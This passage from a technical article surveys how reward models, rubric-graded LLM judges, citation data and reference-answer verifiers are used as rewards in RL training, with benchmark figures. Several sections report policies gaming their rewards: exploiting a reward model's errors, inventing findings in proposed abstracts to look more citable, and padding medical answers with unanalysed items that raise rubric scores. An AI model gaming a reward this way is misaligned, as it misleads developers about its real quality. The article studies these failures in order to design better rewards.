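| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, built on Llama 3.1 | Score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Score | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RRM, 32B | Reasons, then verdict | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Auto-Rubric, 32B | Grades by criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

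An experimental Skywork version also trained on the discarded pairs, with many of their labels reversed, and scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2. But a model with a high average can still do poorly on some tasks. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that Skywork had the highest average over three benchmarks, 90.3, but scored only 64.1 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A system that grades by written criteria scored 81.9 on those instructions. A short program could check many of them without error, so developers have little reason to use a learned score for them.

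Newer benchmarks cover cases that RewardBench 2 leaves out. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one for long documents and one for individual preferences, and *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers answers that mix text and images. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the answers in a pair are similar in general quality, but only one suits a particular user. The best of the leading models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas. A 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 75% in one of them, so larger models had little advantage at guessing what one person wanted.

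### Why accuracy is not enough

How well a benchmark predicts a reward model's performance depends on what the reward model is used for. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The researchers then trained a policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced poor policies, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different line of models than the policy.

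*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose one reward model ranks four drafts correctly, with scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. Another gives the same drafts 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order. The best draft scores 0.015 above average with the first model and 0.45 above average with the second. Unless the scores are rescaled, the second model pushes the policy towards that draft 30 times as hard.

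Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over the policy's own answers the *reward variance*:

variance = E[ (*r*(*x*, *y*) − mean score for *x*)² ], averaged over answers *y* that the policy writes

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), other things being equal. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model may separate good essays from bad ones very well and still give nearly the same score to everything a particular policy writes.

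In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model in place of human judgment so that they could measure the "true" reward exactly. They trained other reward models to imitate it, using different mixtures of answers from the policy and from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance by compressing the true scores without changing their order.

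| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The model with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the experiment compared only a handful of reward models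 and included a perfectly accurate one designed to raise the true reward slowly.

These runs used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO does, so evenly compressed scores would not slow it down. But if the reward model barely distinguishes the answers, GRPO would magnify the model's small errors, as with the condolence letters.

A reward model with high variance but low accuracy doesn't help either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy began to exploit the model's errors. A developer therefore has to measure both accuracy and variance on answers from the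 policy that the reward model will train. A public benchmark can't provide either figure, because its answers come from other models.

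## Write a rubric and have a model grade against it

A reward model learns its standard from thousands of comparisons and stores it in parameters that nobody can read. A developer can instead write the standard as a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria, and have an LLM judge grade every rollout against it. The developer can then change the standard by editing a sentence, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers had already used written criteria this way for safety training, where the rules change often.

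### Five criteria for one answer

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks what to do. Fever at that age can be a sign of a serious infection, so a doctor should see the baby at once. Someone with medical knowledge writes five criteria and assigns points to each, with negative points for a harmful mistake. The judge then reads each answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.

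| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor immediately | +10 | Met | – | – |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | +5 | Met | Met | – |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +3 | – | Met | Met |
| Explains how to measure the temperature accurately | +2 | – | Met | Met |
| Suggests waiting a day to see whether the fever passes | −8 | – | – | Met |
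| Total | | 15 | 10 | −3 |
| Score | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning the marks into a reward:

score = clip( Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ sum of the positive *w*ᵢ )

Here *w*ᵢ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The positive points in the example add up to 20, so answer A scores 15/20. Answer C comes to −3/20, or −0.15. Clipping raises every negative result to 0, so C gets the same reward as an answer that only advised waiting, which would come to −0.40 before clipping. Training would therefore not favor C over that answer.

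If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. Answer B scores above the group's average, so training would make it somewhat more likely, even though it never tells the parent to see a doctor.

Exact checking is a special case of this method. A rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is 42", gives the same reward as an answer key.

### HealthBench

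The best-known collection of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to measure how well models handle health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the collection contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The conversations are realistic but invented, some by a model and others by people trying to make models fail.

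Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 grades each one in a separate call. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single conversation can score below zero because HealthBench clips only the average over all conversations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's marks matched doctors' marks about as well as doctors' marks matched each other. That is a modest standard, since doctors' agreement on these criteria is just under 0.4 after correcting for chance.

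Judges also differ in strictness. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen et al., 2026) used three judges from different companies to grade 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health. The average score was 0.524, but Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above it and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below. The judges still ranked the models in almost the same order. A judge that raises every answer's score by the same amount does no harm in GRPO either, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group.

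GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176 on these conversations, and the best five models scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close to rank. Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored between 0.014 and 0.059 lower than their predecessors, although they had improved on general benchmarks.

### From benchmark to reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to train a policy. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote a rubric for each question, averaging 7.5 criteria, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting.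 The rubric gives five points for applying the formula, five for recommending the safe dose and four for explaining why the two differ.

The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the rubric. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. The main baseline was a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

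Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains over the baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A rise from 20 to 26.2 points, for example, would be a 31% relative gain. The HealthBench result may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and testing. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because the questions have an answer key.

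A second experiment shows where the gain came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

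A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by twelve. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from telling the judge what a good answer to that particular question contains.

### Who writes the criteria

In that experiment, model-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics, provided the model had a reference answer. But *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which superficial features often favour the worse one, and found that model-written rubrics did much worse than expert-written ones. Both results could hold if models are good at turning a known answer into criteria but poor at working out what a request requires.

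*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts avoid such mistakes. For example, a user might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that takes the request literally would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. To avoid this, the experts read several answers and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria.

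They also test each criterion on the judge. The author grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes and checks that the judge's mark changes too. One criterion, that a poem should avoid alliteration, failed because the judge objected to "his heart". The author fixed it by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants.

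Criteria should be narrow, but Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting them too far, because an answer can then earn credit for fragments while being wrong as a whole. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, and the share of criteria it met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of following instructions. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, and they did not test model-written rubrics for comparison.

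Including enough criteria seems to matter more than weighting them exactly right. In another of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a full rubric led to a score of 37.2%, and one with only the essential criteria led to 34.9%. Leaving out the importance labels gave 38.8%, and leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. The pitfalls may not have helped because a model wrote them, and it is hard to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

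### Separate marks or one verdict

Separate marks for each criterion make it easy to see why an answer got its score, and they also seem to be more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which judges tended to agree with people more when given each criterion in a separate call, and less when given a more complex rubric.

Adding up the marks also gives credit for partial success, as counting passed tests does for code. This matters for long rubrics, where full success is less common. If a policy meets each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time, it meets all 20 in only 36% of attempts.

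But marking each criterion separately takes more computation. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, grading takes 120 judge calls per question, compared with 16 if the judge gives each answer one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues also found that the overall rating worked slightly better as a reward, possibly because the judge can give a serious omission more weight than the listed points would.

A cheaper judge may be good enough if it has a rubric. The table shows how policies scored after training with different judges.

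| Judge | Overall rating without a rubric | Overall rating with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most. The smallest judge did gain the most, but the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, so part of the pattern may be noise.

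How well a judge applies a criterion also depends on what the criterion measures. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers agreed with 89.3% of 664 marks that a 20-billion-parameter judge had given to step-by-step solutions (kappa 0.76). In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on an objective rubric, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective ones. A judge still needs taste to recognize originality in fiction, even when the rubric lists it as a criterion.

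Clearer wording doesn't necessarily solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that rewriting criteria to be less ambiguous made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

### Add one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues found that when they trained a model on fiction with a fixed rubric, its training score kept rising, but within a few hundred steps the stories stopped improving according to a stronger judge. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, is meant to sustain improvement without human labels or a stronger model. It uses a frozen copy of the policy from before training as the judge.

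For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories. The judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward for that criterion is its win rate. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest always carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With *k* criteria in use, the weights are:

newest criterion: 1/2

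each earlier criterion: 1 ÷ (2(*k* − 1))

At step 250, for example, there are three criteria. Following the prompt and having a coherent plot each count for a quarter of the reward, and having believable characters, the newest criterion, counts for half. A story that wins 5 of its 7 comparisons on following the prompt, 3 on plot and 6 on characters gets a reward of 0.25 × 5/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.5 × 6/7, or about 0.71.

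Motwani and colleagues chose the interval of 100 steps after a test in which they trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Performance on the criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point shifts the focus of training before the policy over-optimizes for the previous one.

The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 200 training prompts. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They also preferred it on each of six narrower questions, with rates from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. The overall rate is higher than all six, as one would expect if several small advantages add up.

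The evidence that the new method beats a fixed rubric comes from AI judges, because the annotators did not read stories from a policy trained on a fixed rubric. On a benchmark called FictionBench, GPT-5.2 preferred the new policy to the fixed-rubric policy 71.4% of the time. The fixed-rubric policy levelled off at a win rate of 55% to 65% against the base model, while the new one was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. However, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored stories one at a time, it gave the new policy 40.0 out of 100 and the base model 40.8, although it preferred the new policy's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

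Motwani and colleagues also separately tested the pairwise comparisons and the gradual introduction of criteria. They repeated the training on HealthBench with 13 general criteria for health advice.

| Method | FictionBench win rate against the base model | Gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each answer scored alone | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, answers compared in pairs | 69.6% | – |
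| Criteria added gradually, each answer scored alone | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

In fiction, nearly all the gain came from comparing pairs. Each FictionBench run uses only 40 pairs of stories, so the last four points could be chance. On HealthBench, most of the gain came from adding the criteria gradually, probably because the health criteria are easier to verify, so a judge has less need to compare two answers.

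The order of the criteria hardly mattered. Motwani and colleagues arranged them from basic skills to originality, like a writing course, but three random orders reached win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. The policy therefore seems to benefit from training on one quality at a time.

The HealthBench result also bears on whether each prompt needs its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had found that four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, worked worse than prompt-specific rubrics because they missed what each question required. But Motwani and colleagues' 13 general criteria, added gradually, slightly outperformed HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics, which gained 13.5%. The difference was larger on the subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed, where the general criteria gained 25.4% and the prompt-specific rubrics gained 10.5%. The general criteria came partly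 from HealthBench's own rubrics, though, so much of the work of identifying what matters in health advice was already done.

The method reduces the work of writing criteria but requires more judging. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so with all 13 criteria the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt. Motwani and colleagues suggest a tournament that pairs only stories with similar records, which would need far fewer comparisons for large groups.

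### Better at choosing than at writing

A model can improve by judging its own stories only if it is better at choosing a good story than at writing one. The small models that Motwani and colleagues tested were better at choosing, as judged by GPT-5.2, and their advantage grew when they had more stories to choose from.

For two stories, the benefit of choosing has a simple formula:

gap = average difference in quality × (probability of choosing the better story − 1/2)

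This version assumes that the judge is equally accurate on large and small differences. If two stories differ by 10 points on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, its picks will average 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points higher than random picks. A perfect judge's picks would average 5 points higher. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealized training step with the win rate as the reward improves the policy's average quality in proportion to this gain over random choice.

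The formula also shows how self-improvement can stop. The gap shrinks to zero if the policy's stories all become equally good, or if the judge can no longer distinguish better stories from worse ones. If the policy learns to make the judge prefer worse stories, the gap becomes negative and further training makes the stories worse.

Adding criteria gradually may help keep the stories from becoming too similar. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's token choices are, ended at 93% of its starting value with the full method and 73% with the fixed rubric. But the judge stays frozen, so the policy's stories could eventually improve beyond its ability to rank them. The runs ended too early to show when that would happen.

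### Unlisted qualities and indivisible wholes

A rubric scores only the qualities and faults that its writer thought to list. Rubric writers tend to list things an answer should contain. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined, about 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of some content, and under 9% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. Such a rubric measures how many requirements an answer covers, which *Eat Your Precision* (2026) distinguishes from the quality of everything in the answer. *CriPO* (2026) points out that during training, a fixed rubric may also keep testing for weaknesses the policy has overcome and miss new ones.

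Adding more criteria would not solve every problem, because the value of one part of a text can depend on the others. A rubric for condolence letters might deduct points for mentioning the writer's own losses. That deduction would be right for most letters, but if the writer is a friend whose own father died the same year, the mention could be the best line in the letter. A letter can also name the person who died, recall something he said and offer specific help, and still read like a completed checklist. A weighted sum can't represent these cases, because it gives each criterion the same value whatever else the letter contains.

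*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the problem in medicine by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the summed score changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer satisfies every criterion in the group. In the example of the feverish baby, one group could contain seeing a doctor, explaining the danger and not suggesting a wait, and the other the two remaining criteria. If each group is worth the sum of its points, ignoring minus signs, the groups are worth 23 and 5. Answer A then scores 23/28, or 0.82, and answer B falls from 0.50 to 0.18. But answer C also scores 0.18, so the score no longer distinguishes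 B, which doesn't recommend a doctor, from C, which gives dangerous advice.

A gentler alternative is to average the square roots of the marks and square the result, as a fiction benchmark by Lech Mazur does. A story with marks of 9 and 1 then gets 4, while one with two 5s gets 5, so a strength only partly makes up for a weakness.

Combining the marks differently can help even if the criteria stay the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a small model on physicians' criteria that the training did not use. The model scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training on a weighted sum, 34.9 with grouped criteria and 36.7 with one overall verdict on the same training criteria. All three rewards made the answers worse by this standard, and the weighted sum made them worst.

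The sum did no such damage in writing, where the score on criteria left out of training rose by 16 points. This is surprising, because writing is where the whole might seem to matter most. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that a policy may work new material into a story, whereas it tends to add such material at the end of a medical answer.

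## Find a signal that needs no new raters

Reward models and rubrics both take experts' time. But experts also record judgments in their ordinary work. Researchers cite some papers and ignore others, and teachers write model answers to exam questions. A developer can turn these records into a reward without collecting new ratings, though the reward then reflects whatever those people cared about at the time.

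### Citations as labels

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to train a model to judge research ideas. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. From 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 75 citations, for example, was excluded because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs.

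The judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. GRPO trains it using the citation counts as the correct answers, just as it trained the fiction judge using the screenwriters' choices.

In testing, the judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero.

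| Judge | 1,000 test pairs | 904 pairs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B, trained on citations | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3, 30B, trained on citations | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | – |

The trained 30B judge led GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to rank them. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science and worse in maths and physics. Both judged easier pairs than those used in training, because the main test included only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. Accuracy would probably be lower on pairs with closer counts.

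The papers from 2025 appeared after those in the training data. For 194 of these pairs, the papers also appeared after the release of the underlying Qwen model, so that model could not have already learned how they were received. Training still raised the 30B judge's accuracy on those 194 pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%.

Some of what the judge learned applied to other fields. A 30B version trained only on computer science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the version trained on all fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6%, a difference of only nine pairs.

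### A model that proposes ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller, 4B judge as the reward for a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It produces eight ideas per paper, and each idea's reward is its win rate against the other seven.

Tong and colleagues evaluated the ideas in pairs by asking GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which would receive more citations, and took the majority vote. The table shows how often an idea from a trained 30B policy beat one from the same policy before training. Each figure covers 200 starting papers.

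| Judge that supplied the reward | Papers from the training months | Papers from later months |
|---|---|---|
| 4B judge trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The same 4B model without that training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Measured from that baseline, training against an ordinary small model as the judge, with no training on citations, produced about three-quarters of the gain on the first set and more than three-fifths on the second. Training the judge on citations accounted for the rest.

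The trained policy's ideas also beat those of GPT-5.2 in 61.0% of comparisons and those of GLM-5 in 58.5%, but beat those of Gemini 3 Pro in only 43.0%. Before training, the policy had won between 20.5% and 37.5% of these comparisons.

Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so these results show only that models predict they would be cited. The three voters together had chosen the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, which is some evidence that their votes can predict citations. But real abstracts report work that somebody did, while the policy has to write an untested idea as a finished abstract, so it invents the findings. One of its abstracts, on improving exploration in reinforcement learning, claims that the method recovered correct answers the original model could not reach, though nobody had run an experiment.

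This gives the policy an easy way to raise its reward, because an abstract that reports a success looks more citable than one that reports a failure. The untrained policy invents findings too, so we can't tell from the win rates how much of the gain came from bolder claims. Asking the policy for a question, a method and a prediction would remove much of this incentive. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out a sample of the ideas, which would be a better test but much slower.

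### Do citations measure fashion?

A paper can collect citations because it is right, but also because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous. Matching papers by subfield and date removes some of these other influences. Tong and colleagues also tested 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so famous authors and popular topics can't explain most of the gain.

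Within a topic, though, the judge can still reward work for sounding important. It correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would receive more citations than a paper about a tool for extracting information from text, and one of its stated reasons was "Institutional and Brand Influence". That is a sensible reason for predicting citations, but it isn't evidence of the quality of the research. The models that voted on new ideas gave similar reasons. Gemini 3 Pro called one winning proposal "better-branded", and GLM-5 praised another for following current research trends.

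Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on two measures. Given two papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, it picked the one that reviewers had rated higher 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. On papers ranked by attention in news and social media, its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. These results suggest that the judge learned something about both quality and popularity. But the conference pairs came from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of submissions, so many were probably easy. Pairs that reviewers and the public ranked in opposite orders would be more informative.

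The judge's success on papers from 2025 doesn't settle the matter either. Tong and colleagues counted those citations in July 2026, 7 to 19 months after the papers came out. Fashions can easily last that long, and some important papers receive few citations at first, a problem of delayed recognition that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

A citation reward therefore seems better at discarding ideas few people would use than at finding a good idea the field is not ready for. A policy trained on it would also tend to propose what many researchers are already looking for. Models' skill at choosing experiments is easier to test, because researchers can run the experiments and see the results.

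### Learn a rubric from expert writing

For writing, the published text can serve as the record. A developer can remove the introduction from a good paper, ask a model to write a replacement, and assume that the original is better. An LLM judge consistent with this assumption would usually rate the original higher.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary judges prefer model-written sections of academic papers to the published ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote missing sections and judged the results. In direct comparisons, they preferred the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. When a model first wrote a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time. Training a policy on either reward would push it further from how experts write.

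The team, mostly at Meta, therefore adjusted the rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the model's. One model writes a rubric from the rest of the paper, following general instructions on what a rubric should contain. A judge then uses the rubric to score the published section and a model's version. Another model reviews where the published section scored lower and rewrites the general instructions to widen the experts' lead, and the process repeats. The optimization changes only a page of instructions and uses no human ratings.

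This took only seven rounds and 52 examples from 13 papers. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the published sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections.

The first rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should mention, so they favoured sections that tried to summarize the whole paper. The revised rubrics rewarded leaving out what belonged elsewhere. A published section also shows what its author chose to omit, so it can address the weakness of rubrics that mostly reward including content.

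### Train, then look for new faults

Li and colleagues used these rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on 2,244 missing sections. After the first round of training, they learned a new rubric from the faults that remained and trained on both. They then learned a third rubric only for testing. In the table, the published sections score 10 on each rubric.

| Writer | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 |
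|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen trained on rubric 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen trained on rubrics 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the score on its own rubric but badly lowered it on rubric 2. The second round only brought the rubric 2 score back to where it had started. The third column is the fairest test, and there the trained policy improved by 1.2 points and matched Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger general model.

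People preferred the trained policy too. In blind comparisons of sections written for their own papers, the researchers chose its version over the untrained policy's by 16 to 2. In a separate experiment with continuations of published stories, they chose the trained version by 19 to 1. Chance is very unlikely to explain either result. But the raters had designed the method and knew what it was meant to fix, so outside readers might prefer the trained policy less often. The raters also compared it only with the untrained policy.

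The rubric seems to measure quality at least in part, not just whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The researchers grouped papers by how well people had written them and compared each group with GPT-5.6's versions. The human sections scored higher by 1.39 points in the best group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. If the rubric only separated human text from AI text, the gap should have been about the same in all three groups.

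The policy improved more on stories than on Wikipedia articles. Its score on stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, though the test used the same kind of rubric as the training. The best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. On Wikipedia articles, the policy's score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suggest that either the policy or the judge used in training was too weak. The policy may also have lacked the facts it needed, because it had to write each section from only the article's title and the section's heading.

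The method assumes that the expert's text is better, which becomes less reliable as models improve. When a model's version is better, the rubric will penalize its strengths. Once the judge can no longer find a difference in the experts' favour, the published texts can't guide further improvement.

### Count what the judge overlooks

Training on the story rubric also changed the policy's style in ways the judge did not register. Its sentences doubled in length and it wrote fewer paragraphs, moving away from how the human authors wrote. A short program can measure such features exactly, so Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric reward by a second reward, which was higher the closer a continuation came to the original author's in these features.

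| Feature of the story continuations | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Overall match with the human authors | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
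| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code reward corrected the worst distortions without lowering the rubric score. It hardly affected the use of questions and exclamations, and the final overall match was only slightly higher than before any training.

Multiplying the two rewards prevents a dull story from getting a high score just by having the right number of semicolons. But rewarding a match with one author's counts also penalizes a good continuation that uses shorter paragraphs, so the code reward is more useful for preventing drift than for recognizing good style.

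### Match a reference answer

An exam question comes with a more direct record of judgment, the answer its author wrote. That answer can be hard to recognize when it is worded differently. If the reference answer is "hyperkalaemia" and the policy writes "too much potassium in the blood", a program that looks for an exact match will reject the policy's answer.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used a language model to do the matching. They took university exam questions in 48 subjects, from medicine to law, and removed the multiple-choice options. A 7-billion-parameter verifier reads the question, the reference and the last line of the policy's response, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. Its confidence provides a graded reward:

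reward = P(1) ÷ (P(0) + P(1))

If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.72 to "1" and 0.08 to "0", the reward is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.9. This reward, like the share of tests passed, can distinguish between attempts that would all get the same yes-or-no verdict.

The table shows accuracy on 6,000 held-out questions after training with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. The policy started at 15.0%.

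| Reward | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.2% | 22.6% |
| Trained verifier, yes or no | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| Trained verifier, graded | 31.2% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary 7B model as verifier, graded | 10.9% | 27.1% |

The graded reward added more than the switch from exact matching to a yes-or-no verifier did. But it depends on the verifier's confidence reflecting whether an answer is correct. According to Su and colleagues, small models not trained for this job often give correct answers too low a probability. With REINFORCE, using an ordinary 7B model as the verifier made the policy worse than it had been before training. The trained verifier had learned from 160,000 verdicts that a 72-billion-parameter model gave on a policy's attempts.

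In a separate experiment, more training data widened the accuracy gap between the rewards. As the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the graded reward but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching.

These figures may slightly overstate the verifier's performance, because the 72-billion-parameter model used to train it also graded the final test. That model's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.85) and with people's on a sample of 500. The verifier's advantage was smaller on outside benchmarks. With a third training algorithm, policies trained using the verifier scored 3.7 points higher on the exam questions than those trained using exact matching, but 1.0 point higher on maths benchmarks and 2.3 points higher on general ones.

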